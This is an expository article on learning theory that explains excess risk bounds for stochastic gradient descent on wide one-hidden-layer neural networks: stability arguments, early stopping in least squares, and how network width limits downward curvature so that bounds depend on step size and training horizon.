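# Excess risk bounds for stochastic gradient descent on overparameterised neural networks: how step size and number of steps trade off fitting and generalisation

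## What is excess risk, and why does it depend on step size and training length?

An excess risk bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model predicts on new data than the best model of its kind. For neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, researchers state these bounds in terms of the step size η, the number of steps T, the number of training examples n and the network width m. Whoever trains the network chooses η, T and m, so the bounds can also help them decide how large the steps should be and when to stop.

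An unknown probability distribution generates pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of inputs and y is a numerical label. The training sample S consists of n independent pairs from this distribution. A network with weights W maps x to a prediction f_W(x), and the squared loss ½(f_W(x) − y)² measures the error. The population risk L(W) is the expected loss on a new pair. We cannot compute it exactly because the distribution is unknown, so training uses the empirical risk L_S(W), the average loss over the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the difference L(W) − L_S(W).

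Even an ideal predictor seldom has zero population risk. If the labels contain random noise of variance σ², the best possible function still has risk σ²/2. Excess risk therefore subtracts the unavoidable part. It is defined as L(W) − L(W*), where W* denotes the weights with the lowest population risk among networks of the same architecture. For example, if the best network has population risk 0.50 and the trained network has empirical risk 0.45 and population risk 0.56, the trained network's excess risk is 0.06 and its generalisation gap is 0.11. Results proved with kernel methods compare against the best of all functions, which is a stricter standard.

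### The network and the two algorithms

Much of the theory concerns one simple architecture, a network with a single hidden layer of m units:

f_W(x) = μ_1 φ(⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + μ_m φ(⟨w_m, x⟩)

Each unit k takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector w_k and passes the result through an activation function φ, a smooth bounded curve such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent. Training changes only the vectors w_k. The output weights μ_k stay fixed at ±1/√m, so no single unit has much influence when m is large. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) analysed this model under gradient descent, and *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) extended the analysis to SGD. With inputs of dimension d, the network has dm trainable weights,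 and it is overparameterised when dm exceeds n. This happens easily, since a network with 1,000-dimensional inputs and 10,000 hidden units already has ten million weights.

Gradient descent (GD) starts from weights W_0 and repeatedly moves against the gradient of the empirical risk:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L_S(W_t)

Each step of gradient descent (GD) uses the gradient of the loss on all n examples. SGD instead uses the gradient on one example, drawn independently and uniformly at random with replacement. A pass is n steps of SGD. Because examples can repeat, a pass over a large sample misses about 37% of them and uses some others more than once. One step of GD requires as many single-example gradients as a whole pass of SGD.

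How large a step is safe depends on smoothness. A loss is ρ-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than at rate ρ as the weights move:

‖∇ℓ(W) − ∇ℓ(W′)‖ ≤ ρ‖W − W′‖

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. If ρ is large, the gradient can change quickly as the weights move, so a long step can overshoot. Lei and colleagues require η ≤ 1/(2ρ). For the network above, the 1/√m scaling keeps ρ from growing with the width, so the largest permitted step is the same for a thousand units as for a million.

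The product ηT is the training horizon. A hundred steps of size 0.01 and ten steps of size 0.1 have the same horizon, and they move the weights roughly the same distance. In Lei and colleagues' analysis, the distance of the weights from W_0 grows no faster than the square root of ηT if the network is wide enough.

### Three sources of excess risk

To bound the excess risk, Lei and colleagues compare the trained network with an intermediate one. Let V be the weights that minimise

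L(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(ηT)

This comparison network predicts well on the whole distribution but pays a penalty for lying far from the starting weights. The penalty weakens as the horizon grows. V depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so its empirical risk equals its population risk on average. Adding and subtracting terms then splits the expected excess risk E[L(W_T)] − L(W*) into three parts, where E averages over the sample and the random draws of SGD:

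| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | E[L(W_T) − L_S(W_T)] |
| Optimisation error | E[L_S(W_T) − L_S(V) − ‖V − W_0‖²/(ηT)] |
| Approximation term | L(V) + ‖V − W_0‖²/(ηT) − L(W*) |

The approximation term never increases as the horizon grows. A longer horizon allows comparison with networks V further from W_0, which can help if the networks near W_0 all fit the distribution poorly. How fast the term falls depends on the problem. If a best network lies at a fixed distance from W_0, the term is at most that distance squared divided by ηT.

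The generalisation gap, by contrast, tends to grow as the weights move further during training. They adapt more to accidents of the particular sample, so the training loss becomes a less reliable guide to the loss on new data. Theorists bound this gap using stability, which measures how much the trained weights change when one training example changes.

The optimisation error is less intuitive because its definition subtracts an allowance from the trained network's loss. The allowance, ‖V − W_0‖²/(ηT), accounts for the time training needs to cover the distance to V. If the empirical risk is convex, GD with a step size of at most 1/ρ keeps the optimisation error at or below zero for any horizon ηT. A neural network's empirical risk is not convex, which adds a term that grows with ηT and shrinks with the width m, so the theorems require wider networks for longer training. SGD adds a further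 term, proportional to η, from the randomness of the examples it draws. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore makes SGD less noisy, even though ηT stays the same. Unlike under GD, the training loss does not fall at every step of SGD, so Lei and colleagues bound the average excess risk over all the SGD iterates instead of the risk of the last one.

### The trade-off in linear least squares

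Linear regression shows the same conflict, and there it can be calculated exactly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the empirical risk is a quadratic function of the weights. This function curves steeply along some directions in weight space, because the inputs vary a lot there, and is nearly flat along others. Let λ be the curvature along one of these principal directions. As *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) points out, GD treats each direction separately, with its own shrinkage factor.

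Take one direction and let b̂ be the coefficient that fits the training data best. The gradient is λ times the distance from b̂, so each step of GD multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. Starting from zero, after T steps the coefficient is

b_T = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T) b̂

The fraction in front of b̂ also follows from the sum of powers that *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) derives by unrolling the recursion. With η = 0.1 and T = 10, it is about 65% for a direction with λ = 1 and about 1% for one with λ = 0.01, so GD has covered most of the distance to b̂ in the steep direction but very little in the flat one. Halving η to 0.05 and doubling T to 20 only changes the 65% to 64%, because for small steps the fraction is close to 1 − exp(−ληT), which depends on η and T only through their product.

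Flat directions are also the ones where the data are least informative. The noise in b̂ has variance σ²/(nλ), a hundred times larger at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 1. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the resulting error for gradient flow, the limit of GD with very small steps. It is a sum over directions of the signal that training has not yet fitted and the noise that it has. For prediction, one multiplies each direction's error by its curvature. If g is the fitted fraction and b the true coefficient, the direction then contributes

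λ(1 − g)²b² + g²σ²/n

to the squared prediction error, which is twice the excess risk because of the ½ in the loss. Once fully fitted, every direction costs the same σ²/n in noise, however flat it is, while the signal it can recover is only λb². A flat direction is a bad bargain unless its true coefficient is large.

A small example shows the effect of the horizon. Let n = 100, σ² = 1 and η = 0.1. The inputs stay fixed, so the only new randomness is in the labels. One steep direction (λ = 1) has true coefficient 1, and fifty flat directions (λ = 0.01) have true coefficient 0.

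| Steps T | Horizon ηT | Signal not yet fitted | Noise fitted | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

Stopping after 40 steps gives an error about fifty times smaller than training to convergence, even though the training loss keeps falling throughout. The example favours early stopping because all the signal is in the steep direction. If the flat directions had large true coefficients, stopping after 40 steps would lose that signal.

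### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the empirical risk reaches its minimum, in order to predict better. Practitioners usually set some examples aside and stop when the error on them starts to rise. Theoretical work instead derives a stopping time from n, η and properties of the problem. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, trace the idea to 1970s work on iterative methods for linear inverse problems. In a simulation, they used GD with step size 0.25 to estimate a V-shaped function from 100 noisy observations. The prediction error fell quickly, reached its minimum within roughly 20 steps, and then rose. Their stopping rule needs no held-out data and depends on the running sum of the step sizes, which is ηT when the step size is constant.

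Early stopping resembles ridge regression, which adds to the training loss an explicit penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The matching penalty strength is 1/(ηT), the same factor that multiplies the squared distance in the definition of V. Ali and colleagues proved that, at any stopping time, the error of gradient flow in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every problem in a broad class of linear regressions, the excess risk of suitably stopped GD is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, and that for some of these problems it is far lower.

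That agreement does not carry over entirely to SGD. A single pass has only n steps, and smoothness limits their size, so the effective penalty cannot drop much below log(n)/n, and directions with less curvature than that stay largely unfitted. GD can run for any number of steps, but it does not always do better. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem in which one-pass SGD has excess risk of order log(n)/n, while GD cannot do better than order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time. The least-squares case explains why the number of steps matters, but we cannot infer SGD's performance from GD's.

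### Why counting parameters does not help

An older approach ignores the training algorithm and bounds the generalisation gap for every network in a class at once, including the trained one. The bound is of order √(capacity/n), where capacity measures how rich the class is and n is the number of training examples. If capacity is roughly the number of weights, this bound can be too large to be useful. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens, with n = 13,007 examples, d = 1,024 inputs and up to m = 262,144 hidden units. For the largest network, a bound of order √(dm/n) is about 144, before constants and logarithms, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

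Better constants would not make such a bound useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same architecture again fitted every training image, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of chance. A bound computed from the architecture alone has the same value in both cases, so it must be large enough to cover the gap between training and test accuracy with random labels.

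One remedy is to consider only the networks that training is likely to reach. One such bound uses how far each unit's weights have moved from their starting values, weighted by the size of the unit's output weights. In Lei and Xie's experiments, it stayed below 1 even for the widest networks. The training horizon limits that movement, so a bound can depend on η and T where older bounds depended on the number of parameters.

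Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that parameter counts were always a poor proxy for complexity and that established tools already explain why large networks generalise. He cites a bound that guarantees, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Such bounds use the training loss and compressed size of the finished network, whichever optimiser produced it. They can bound a network's error after training, but they do not include η or T, so they give no direct guidance on how to choose them.

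Zhang and colleagues also identified a problem with analysing the algorithm. Uniform stability, the classical measure of an algorithm's sensitivity to its data, takes the worst case over all possible samples. It therefore has the same value whether the training labels are true or random, so distinguishing the two cases requires a measure that depends on the data.

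## How does sensitivity to one training example limit the generalisation gap?

The generalisation gap can be written exactly in terms of what happens when one training example changes. Let A(S) be the weights that an algorithm A produces from the sample S = (z_1, …, z_n), where each z_i is a pair (x_i, y_i). Draw a second sample z′_1, …, z′_n independently from the same distribution, and let S^(i) be the sample that has z′_i in place of z_i. Then

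E[L(A(S)) − L_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S^(i)); z_i) − ℓ(A(S); z_i)]

where ℓ(W; z) is the loss of the network with weights W on the example z. The algorithm never saw z_i when it produced A(S^(i)), so z_i is a new example for those weights, and their expected loss on it is a population risk. Since S^(i) has the same distribution as S, it is the expected population risk of A(S). The second terms average to the expected empirical risk. The gap is therefore the average rise in the loss on an example when a fresh one takes its place in the training set. The identity holds for any loss and any algorithm.

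The sample mean gives a simple check. Suppose the labels have variance σ² and the algorithm always predicts the mean of the n training labels. Its expected loss is ½σ²(1 − 1/n) on a training label and ½σ²(1 + 1/n) on a new one, so the generalisation gap is σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the two losses are 0.495 and 0.505, and the gap is 0.01.

### Two measures of stability

Uniform stability, the worst-case measure, requires a single number u such that

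E_A[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ u

for every example z and every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. The expectation E_A covers only the algorithm's own random choices. Every term in the replace-one identity is then at most u, and so is the expected gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this measure in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to randomised algorithms such as SGD.

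Uniform stability can fail even when an algorithm's generalisation gap is small. If the labels in the example above follow a normal distribution, the sample mean has a gap of only σ²/n, but no finite u works because one extreme label can change the loss by any amount.

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst case by an average and measured the change in the weights instead of the loss. An algorithm has on-average model stability ε if

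(1/n) Σ_i E‖A(S) − A(S^(i))‖² ≤ ε²

where E now averages over the samples too. For the sample mean, ε² is 2σ²/n². Because this measure depends on the data distribution, it can differ between true labels and random ones.

The easy way to turn a bound on the change in the weights into a bound on the change in the loss is to assume that the loss is G-Lipschitz, meaning that its gradient never exceeds some constant G in length. The loss then changes by at most G times the distance between the weights. This assumption fails even for linear regression with squared loss, where the gradient (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x grows without limit as w does. Lei and Ying also point out that G can be prohibitively large for deep networks.

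### A bound that includes the training loss

Lei and Ying's lemma needs smoothness but no bound on the gradients. If the loss on every example is non-negative and ρ-smooth, then

E[L(A(S)) − L_S(A(S))] ≤ ρε²/2 + ε√(2ρ E[L_S(A(S))])

The proof starts from the replace-one identity. Smoothness means that the loss lies below a parabola that touches it at W. If the weights change by h, the loss therefore rises by at most

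⟨∇ℓ(W; z), h⟩ + (ρ/2)‖h‖²

We set W = A(S), h = A(S^(i)) − A(S) and z = z_i, and average over i. The quadratic terms contribute at most ρε²/2. Each remaining inner product is at most the length of the gradient at z_i times the length of h.

Those gradients are small where the loss is small. By the same parabola, a step of size 1/ρ against the gradient lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2ρ). The loss cannot fall below zero, so ‖∇ℓ(W; z)‖² ≤ 2ρℓ(W; z). The average squared gradient over the training examples is therefore at most 2ρL_S(A(S)), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average product by ε√(2ρE[L_S(A(S))]). For the sample mean with σ² = 1 and n = 100, the lemma gives a bound of 0.0142, not far above the true gap of 0.01.

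The lemma gives a much smaller bound when the training loss is low. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it bounds the gap by about 0.010 if the training loss is 0.5, and by about 0.0002 if the training loss is 0.0001. The second bound is about fifty times smaller, although the weights are equally sensitive in both cases.

A low training loss also makes SGD itself more stable, because the swapped example then has a small gradient and hardly moves the weights. For convex losses and a constant step size η ≤ 2/ρ, Lei and Ying's stability bound after t steps implies

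ε² ≤ (8eρ(1 + t/n)η²/n) × (sum of the expected training losses along the way)

where e ≈ 2.718. Consider one pass, T = n. If the best model has positive risk, the training losses stay of constant order, and a step size of order 1/√n gives ε of order 1/√n and a gap of the same order. In the low-noise case L(W*) = 0, a constant step size keeps the sum of the losses bounded. Then ε is again of order 1/√n, but the training loss of the averaged weights is of order 1/n, so the gap is only of order 1/n. Lei and Ying prove excess risk bounds of these two orders for a weighted average of the SGD iterates. At n = 10,000 the difference is between 0.01 and 0.0001, before constants. A bound that uses a fixed G in place of the training loss stays at 1/√n even without noise.

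### Convex losses: the gap grows with the training horizon

Hardt and colleagues bound the stability of SGD by comparing two runs that start from the same weights and draw the same sequence of indices, but whose samples differ in one example. Let δ_t be the distance between their weights after t steps. With probability 1 − 1/n, the next step uses an example that both samples share. With probability 1/n, it uses the example that differs, which can increase the distance by at most 2ηG because neither run takes a step longer than ηG.

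If the loss is convex and η ≤ 2/ρ, a shared example never pushes the runs apart. Write d for the difference between their weights and g for the difference between their gradients on that example. After the step, the squared distance is

‖d − ηg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2η⟨g, d⟩ + η²‖g‖²

If the loss is convex and ρ-smooth, ⟨g, d⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/ρ, so the last two terms add up to at most −η(2/ρ − η)‖g‖², which is not positive when η ≤ 2/ρ. For example, on a one-dimensional parabola with curvature λ, each such step multiplies the distance between two points by |1 − ηλ|, which is at most one.

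Only the swapped example can therefore increase the distance, by an average of at most 2ηG/n per step. Summing over T steps and multiplying by G gives

generalisation gap ≤ 2G²ηT/n

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With G = 1, η = 0.01 and one pass over any number of examples, the gap is at most 0.02. The dependence on T and n is the best possible under these assumptions. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed convex, smooth, Lipschitz losses for which the uniform stability grows like the sum of the step sizes divided by n.

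Smoothness matters even though ρ does not appear in the bound. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves that without smoothness, the stability bound for a single pass with the usual step size of order 1/√n is vacuous, and that no analysis can avoid this in high dimension.

Hardt and colleagues combined stability with a classical bound on the training loss. If D is the distance from the starting weights to a minimiser of the empirical risk, the average of the SGD iterates has an empirical risk within D²/(2ηT) + G²η/2 of the minimum. Averaging also halves the stability bound, to G²ηT/n. With the best choice of η, the total excess risk is at most

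(DG/√n) × √(2 + n/T)

For D = G = 1, n = 10,000 and one pass, the bound is 0.017, at a step size of about 0.0058 and a horizon ηT of about 58. Further passes lower the bound slightly, towards 0.014, if the step size shrinks enough to keep the horizon at or below about 71. In this convex case, a horizon of order √n balances fitting and generalisation.

### Non-convex losses: the distance can grow exponentially

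Without convexity, a step on a shared example can drive the two runs apart. Smoothness still limits how much their gradients differ, so one step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + ηρ. The loss −ρw²/2 reaches this limit, because each step moves w to (1 + ηρ)w and so multiplies the distance between the runs by exactly 1 + ηρ.

Repeating this for T steps gives a factor of (1 + ηρ)^T, which is close to exp(ρηT) when the steps are small. The swapped example adds at most 2ηG/n per step on average, as before, but each later step can now magnify what it added. The expected distance is then at most

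(2G/(ρn)) × ((1 + ηρ)^T − 1)

The table compares this with the convex bound for ρ = G = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

| Steps T | Distance bound, convex | Factor 1.1^T | Distance bound, non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 2.6 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 117 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 13,800 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 190 million | 38,000 |

After 100 steps SGD has used at most 1% of the data, and the bound is already useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Smaller steps do not help if the step size times the number of steps stays the same. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 and training for 1,000 steps instead of 100 increases the factor from 13,800 to 21,000. On-average model stability does not help either, because the squared distance in Lei and Ying's non-convex recursion is multiplied by (1 + ηρ)² at each step.

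No proof that assumes only smoothness can remove the exponential, because Zhang and colleagues constructed non-convex losses for which two SGD runs with a constant step size separate exponentially fast. Hardt and colleagues found much slower separation in real networks. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on image or text data that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The worst-case losses are evidently poor models of these networks, so a useful theorem has to assume something that rules them out.

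Such a theorem does not need full convexity. Lei and Ying studied problems in which the loss on a single example may be non-convex but the empirical risk, the average over all n, is convex. A step on one example can then move the runs apart, but this effect does not persist when averaged over the examples, and the growth factor for the squared distance falls to 1 + η²ρ² per step. With ηρ = 0.1, the accumulated factor is 2.7 after 100 steps. A step size of order 1/√T keeps the accumulated factor bounded for any number of steps, and Lei and Ying recover the 1/√n rate. This result does not cover neural networks, because their empirical risk is not convex.

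### Why shrinking the steps does not rescue the bound

Hardt and colleagues' solution was to let the step size decay like c/t, where t is the step number and c is a constant. As Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, the accumulated factor is roughly the exponential of ρ times the sum of the step sizes. It grows only polynomially in T, the total number of steps, only if that sum grows no faster than log T, which calls for step sizes of order 1/t. With ρ = c = 1, the factor is exactly 2/1 × 3/2 × … × (T + 1)/T = T + 1, or 101 after 100 steps.

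The proof also uses the fact that the two runs stay identical until SGD first draws the swapped example. The probability that this happens within the first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n, so the runs usually separate only after the largest steps are over. Hardt and colleagues call this the burn-in period. Choosing t_0 to balance the two risks, they obtain, for losses between 0 and 1, a gap of order

T^(ρc/(1 + ρc)) / n

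For ρ = c = G = 1 and one pass over 10,000 examples, Hardt and colleagues' bound is 0.028, including constants. Gradient descent has no burn-in because every step uses every example, and they could not prove any reasonable stability for it in the non-convex case. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the weights diverged considerably more when the swapped example came at the start of each pass than at the end, which supports the burn-in argument.

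So the 1/t schedule does control the generalisation gap. But it does so largely by cutting the training horizon, which is now the sum of the step sizes:

| Steps T | Constant step 0.1 | Step 1/√t | Step 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 198.5 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,998.5 | 14.4 |

If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can travel at most G times the sum of the step sizes. With G = 1 and a step size of 1/t at step t, SGD needs at least 270 million steps to reach a good network at distance 20 from its starting weights. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) argues more generally that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the distance, and that after that many steps the stability bound no longer implies useful generalisation.

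The convex example above needed a horizon of 58. With a step size of 1/t, reaching it would take about 7 × 10^24 steps, and Hardt and colleagues' bound on the gap would then be about 700 million. Raising the step size to 6/t reaches the horizon within one pass over 10,000 examples, but the bound on the gap is then 0.45, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The first few step sizes would also be far above 1/(2ρ), the maximum in Lei and colleagues' theorems.

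An excess risk bound needs both a small gap and a low training loss, and the 1/t schedule guarantees only the first. Richards and Kuzborskij combined this schedule with the known rate at which gradient descent fits very wide networks, and found that the resulting bound on training loss stays of constant order however long training lasts. Lei and colleagues likewise judge that 1/t steps do not reduce the optimisation error enough. These limits apply to the guarantee, and some problems, particularly strongly curved convex ones, can still train quickly with such steps. In practice the schedule tends to be slow. When Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and better accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

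*Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) shows that a method that is very stable across a whole class of problems cannot also converge very fast on all of them. For convex losses, a method can still be stable and fast enough to achieve a rate of 1/√n, but for general non-convex losses, the known bounds leave almost no room to combine stability with speed.

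Later work has tried several ways round the problem. One is to assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the training loss can be far from its minimum only where its gradient is large. Stability then holds with larger steps, and the gap is of order 1/n times a condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. Richards and Kuzborskij note that this number grows in proportion to n for wide networks with typical random inputs, so the bound stops improving with more data.

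Another approach, used in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), is to study how much the gradients, rather than the losses, differ between the sample and the population. This suits non-convex problems, where theory can often guarantee a small gradient but not a low loss. However, a small gradient only places the weights near a stationary point, where the excess risk may be large.

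Ma and colleagues relax the schedule for homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. For the one-hidden-layer networks considered here, Richards and Kuzborskij, and Lei and colleagues, keep the step size constant and question the factor 1 + ηρ. This factor is for the worst case, in which the loss curves downwards as sharply as smoothness permits at every step, but a wide network's loss curves downwards much less sharply.

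## Why does a wide network train almost like a convex problem?

The output of a wide network is a sum of many small terms, one for each hidden unit. Training can change this sum a lot while moving each unit's weights only slightly, and a smooth activation function is almost linear over such a small change. The squared loss would be convex if every unit were exactly linear in its weights, so the loss of a wide network is close to convex near the starting weights. The proofs depend on how close to convex the loss is and how far from the starting weights it stays that way.

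To simplify the constants, we assume that inputs have length at most 1, that labels lie between −1 and 1, and that the activation function φ and its first two derivatives are at most 1 in absolute value, as they are for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. We also assume that the network's initial output is zero, which we can arrange by pairing identical units with opposite output weights. The initial loss on any example is then at most ½, and the smoothness constant ρ is about 2. The theorems allow any fixed limits on these quantities. Different limits change the constants but not the powers of η, T, n and m.

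### How sharply the loss can curve downwards

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the principal directions in weight space, and a smooth function is convex if none of them is negative anywhere. For the squared loss on one example (x, y), the Hessian is

∇²ℓ = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f

where f is the network's output at x. The matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, because its curvature along any direction v is ⟨∇f, v⟩². All the downward curvature must come from the residual f − y times the Hessian of the network itself.

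Richards and Kuzborskij bound this network Hessian using its structure. Each unit has its own weight vector and the output weights are fixed, so the second derivative of f with respect to the weights of two different units is zero. The matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per unit:

block k = μ_k φ″(⟨w_k, x⟩) x xᵀ

Since μ_k is ±1/√m, every eigenvalue of each block is at most 1/√m in absolute value. The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks, so the same bound holds for the whole matrix, and the bounds for individual blocks do not add together.

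Unlike the Hessian, the gradient need not shrink as the network widens. Its squared length is a sum over all m units of terms of size at most 1/m, so it can stay near 1 at any width. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) traces this difference to two ways of measuring a vector. A vector of m entries, each equal to 1/√m, has Euclidean length 1, but its largest entry is 1/√m. The gradient depends on the length and the Hessian on the largest entry. The loss of a wide network can therefore curve upwards as sharply as that of a narrow one, while its downward curvature shrinks.

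*Fit without fear* (2021) stresses that size alone does not guarantee this. If the network passed its sum of units through another curved function ψ, its Hessian would gain the term ψ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ, which does not shrink as the width grows.

The residual still needs a limit. It is at most 1 at the starting weights W_0, and moving the weights changes the output by at most the distance moved:

|f_W(x) − f_{W_0}(x)| ≤ (1/√m) Σ_k ‖w_k − w_{k,0}‖ ≤ ‖W − W_0‖

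where w_{k,0} is the starting value of w_k. The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Multiplying the two limits gives the curvature bound:

smallest eigenvalue of ∇²ℓ(W) ≥ −(1 + ‖W − W_0‖)/√m

At distance 10 from the initial weights, the loss has downward curvature of at most 0.11 for a network with 10,000 units and at most 0.011 for one with a million. The bound is useful only near the initial weights, because at a distance of order √m, where m is the number of units, it allows downward curvature of order 1, which smoothness alone already guarantees.

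A function whose Hessian has no eigenvalue below −κ is weakly convex with parameter κ. Adding (κ/2)‖W‖² to it makes it convex. Within distance R ≥ 1 of the starting weights, the loss on each example is weakly convex with κ = 2R/√m. Taylor's theorem then implies that it almost lies above its tangents:

ℓ(W) ≥ ℓ(W′) + ⟨∇ℓ(W′), W − W′⟩ − κ‖W − W′‖²

For a convex loss the last term is absent.

The power of m depends on the size of the output weights. If they have size m^(−c), the weak convexity parameter of the squared loss scales with m^(1/2 − 2c), according to *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023). The usual choice c = 1/2 gives 1/√m, and c = 1 gives m^(−3/2). But with smaller output weights, the hidden weights may have to move further to produce the same change in output. Richards and Rabbat (2021), in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly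 Convex Losses*, argue from theory and experiments that such scaling biases training towards weights with larger norms.

### How far the weights travel

The curvature bound is useful only if the weights stay near W_0. After T steps of size η, their distance from W_0 is at most of order √(ηT), whereas adding up the lengths of all the steps gives an estimate proportional to ηT.

For gradient descent (GD), the reason is that every step lowers the training loss. With η ≤ 1/(2ρ), smoothness gives

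L_S(W_{t+1}) ≤ L_S(W_t) − (3η/4)‖∇L_S(W_t)‖²

The training loss starts at ½ or less and cannot fall below zero, so the squared gradient lengths along the whole path add up to at most 2/(3η). GD cannot take many long steps, since each one uses up some of this fixed supply. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the T gradient lengths is at most √T times the square root of that total, and multiplying by η gives

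‖W_T − W_0‖ ≤ √(2ηT/3) ≤ √(ηT)

For a horizon of 100, the weights move a distance of at most 10, whatever the network's width. Richards and Kuzborskij use a bound of this form in their analysis of gradient descent.

The argument fails for SGD, whose training loss can rise from one step to the next. Lei and colleagues track the distance from the start directly. If ℓ is the loss on the example drawn at step t, then

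‖W_{t+1} − W_0‖² = ‖W_t − W_0‖² + 2η⟨∇ℓ(W_t), W_0 − W_t⟩ + η²‖∇ℓ(W_t)‖²

Weak convexity limits the inner product to ℓ(W_0) − ℓ(W_t) + κ‖W_t − W_0‖². The squared gradient is again at most 2ρℓ(W_t), so with η ≤ 1/(2ρ) the last term is at most ηℓ(W_t). The inner product contributes −2ηℓ(W_t), which more than cancels it. The current loss drops out, however large it is, and what remains is

‖W_{t+1} − W_0‖² ≤ ‖W_t − W_0‖² + 2ηℓ(W_0) + 2ηκ‖W_t − W_0‖²

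Because ℓ(W_0) is at most ½, the middle term adds no more than η per step, or ηT in total. If the loss were convex, κ would be zero and the proof would be complete.

The remaining term creates a circle. The value of κ depends on how far the weights have travelled, and the distance they travel depends on κ. Lei and colleagues escape it by induction. Suppose that the squared distance has stayed at or below 2ηT up to some step. Then κ is at most 2√(2ηT/m) on the path so far, and the terms containing κ have added at most 2ηTκ × 2ηT. If the network is wide enough that 2ηTκ ≤ ½, this is no more than ηT. Together with the ηT from the starting loss, the squared distance after the next step is still at most 2ηT. The bound therefore passes from each step to the next:

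‖W_t − W_0‖ ≤ √(2ηT) for every t ≤ T, if m ≥ 128(ηT)³

The bound holds for every sequence of examples that SGD might draw, not only on average. It is only √2 times the bound for GD, but the GD bound needs no condition on the width. The width condition for SGD involves the cube of ηT because the horizon ηT multiplies a curvature proportional to √(ηT/m), and their product has to stay below a constant.

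With a horizon of 100, SGD moves the weights by at most about 14. Across a million units, that is a root-mean-square movement of 0.014 per unit, and the activation function is nearly linear over such a short distance.

### How fast two runs separate

Let d again be the difference between the weights of two SGD runs whose samples differ in one example. On a shared example, the difference between the two gradients equals Hd, where H is the average of the loss's Hessian along the straight line between the two sets of weights. After the step, the difference is

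(I − ηH)d

where I is the identity matrix. Both runs lie within √(2ηT) of W_0, so every point on the line between them does too. The eigenvalues of H therefore lie between −κ and ρ. With η ≤ 1/(2ρ), upward curvature can only pull the runs together, and downward curvature stretches the distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηκ. The general non-convex bound had 1 + ηρ in its place.

Over T steps, the factor is at most

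exp(ηTκ) = exp(C · ηT · √(ηT/m))

where C is a constant that depends on the limits on inputs, labels and activation function. It is about 2.8 under the assumptions above. The table sets C = 1 and ηT = 100.

| Width m | Downward curvature | Growth factor over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 2.7 |
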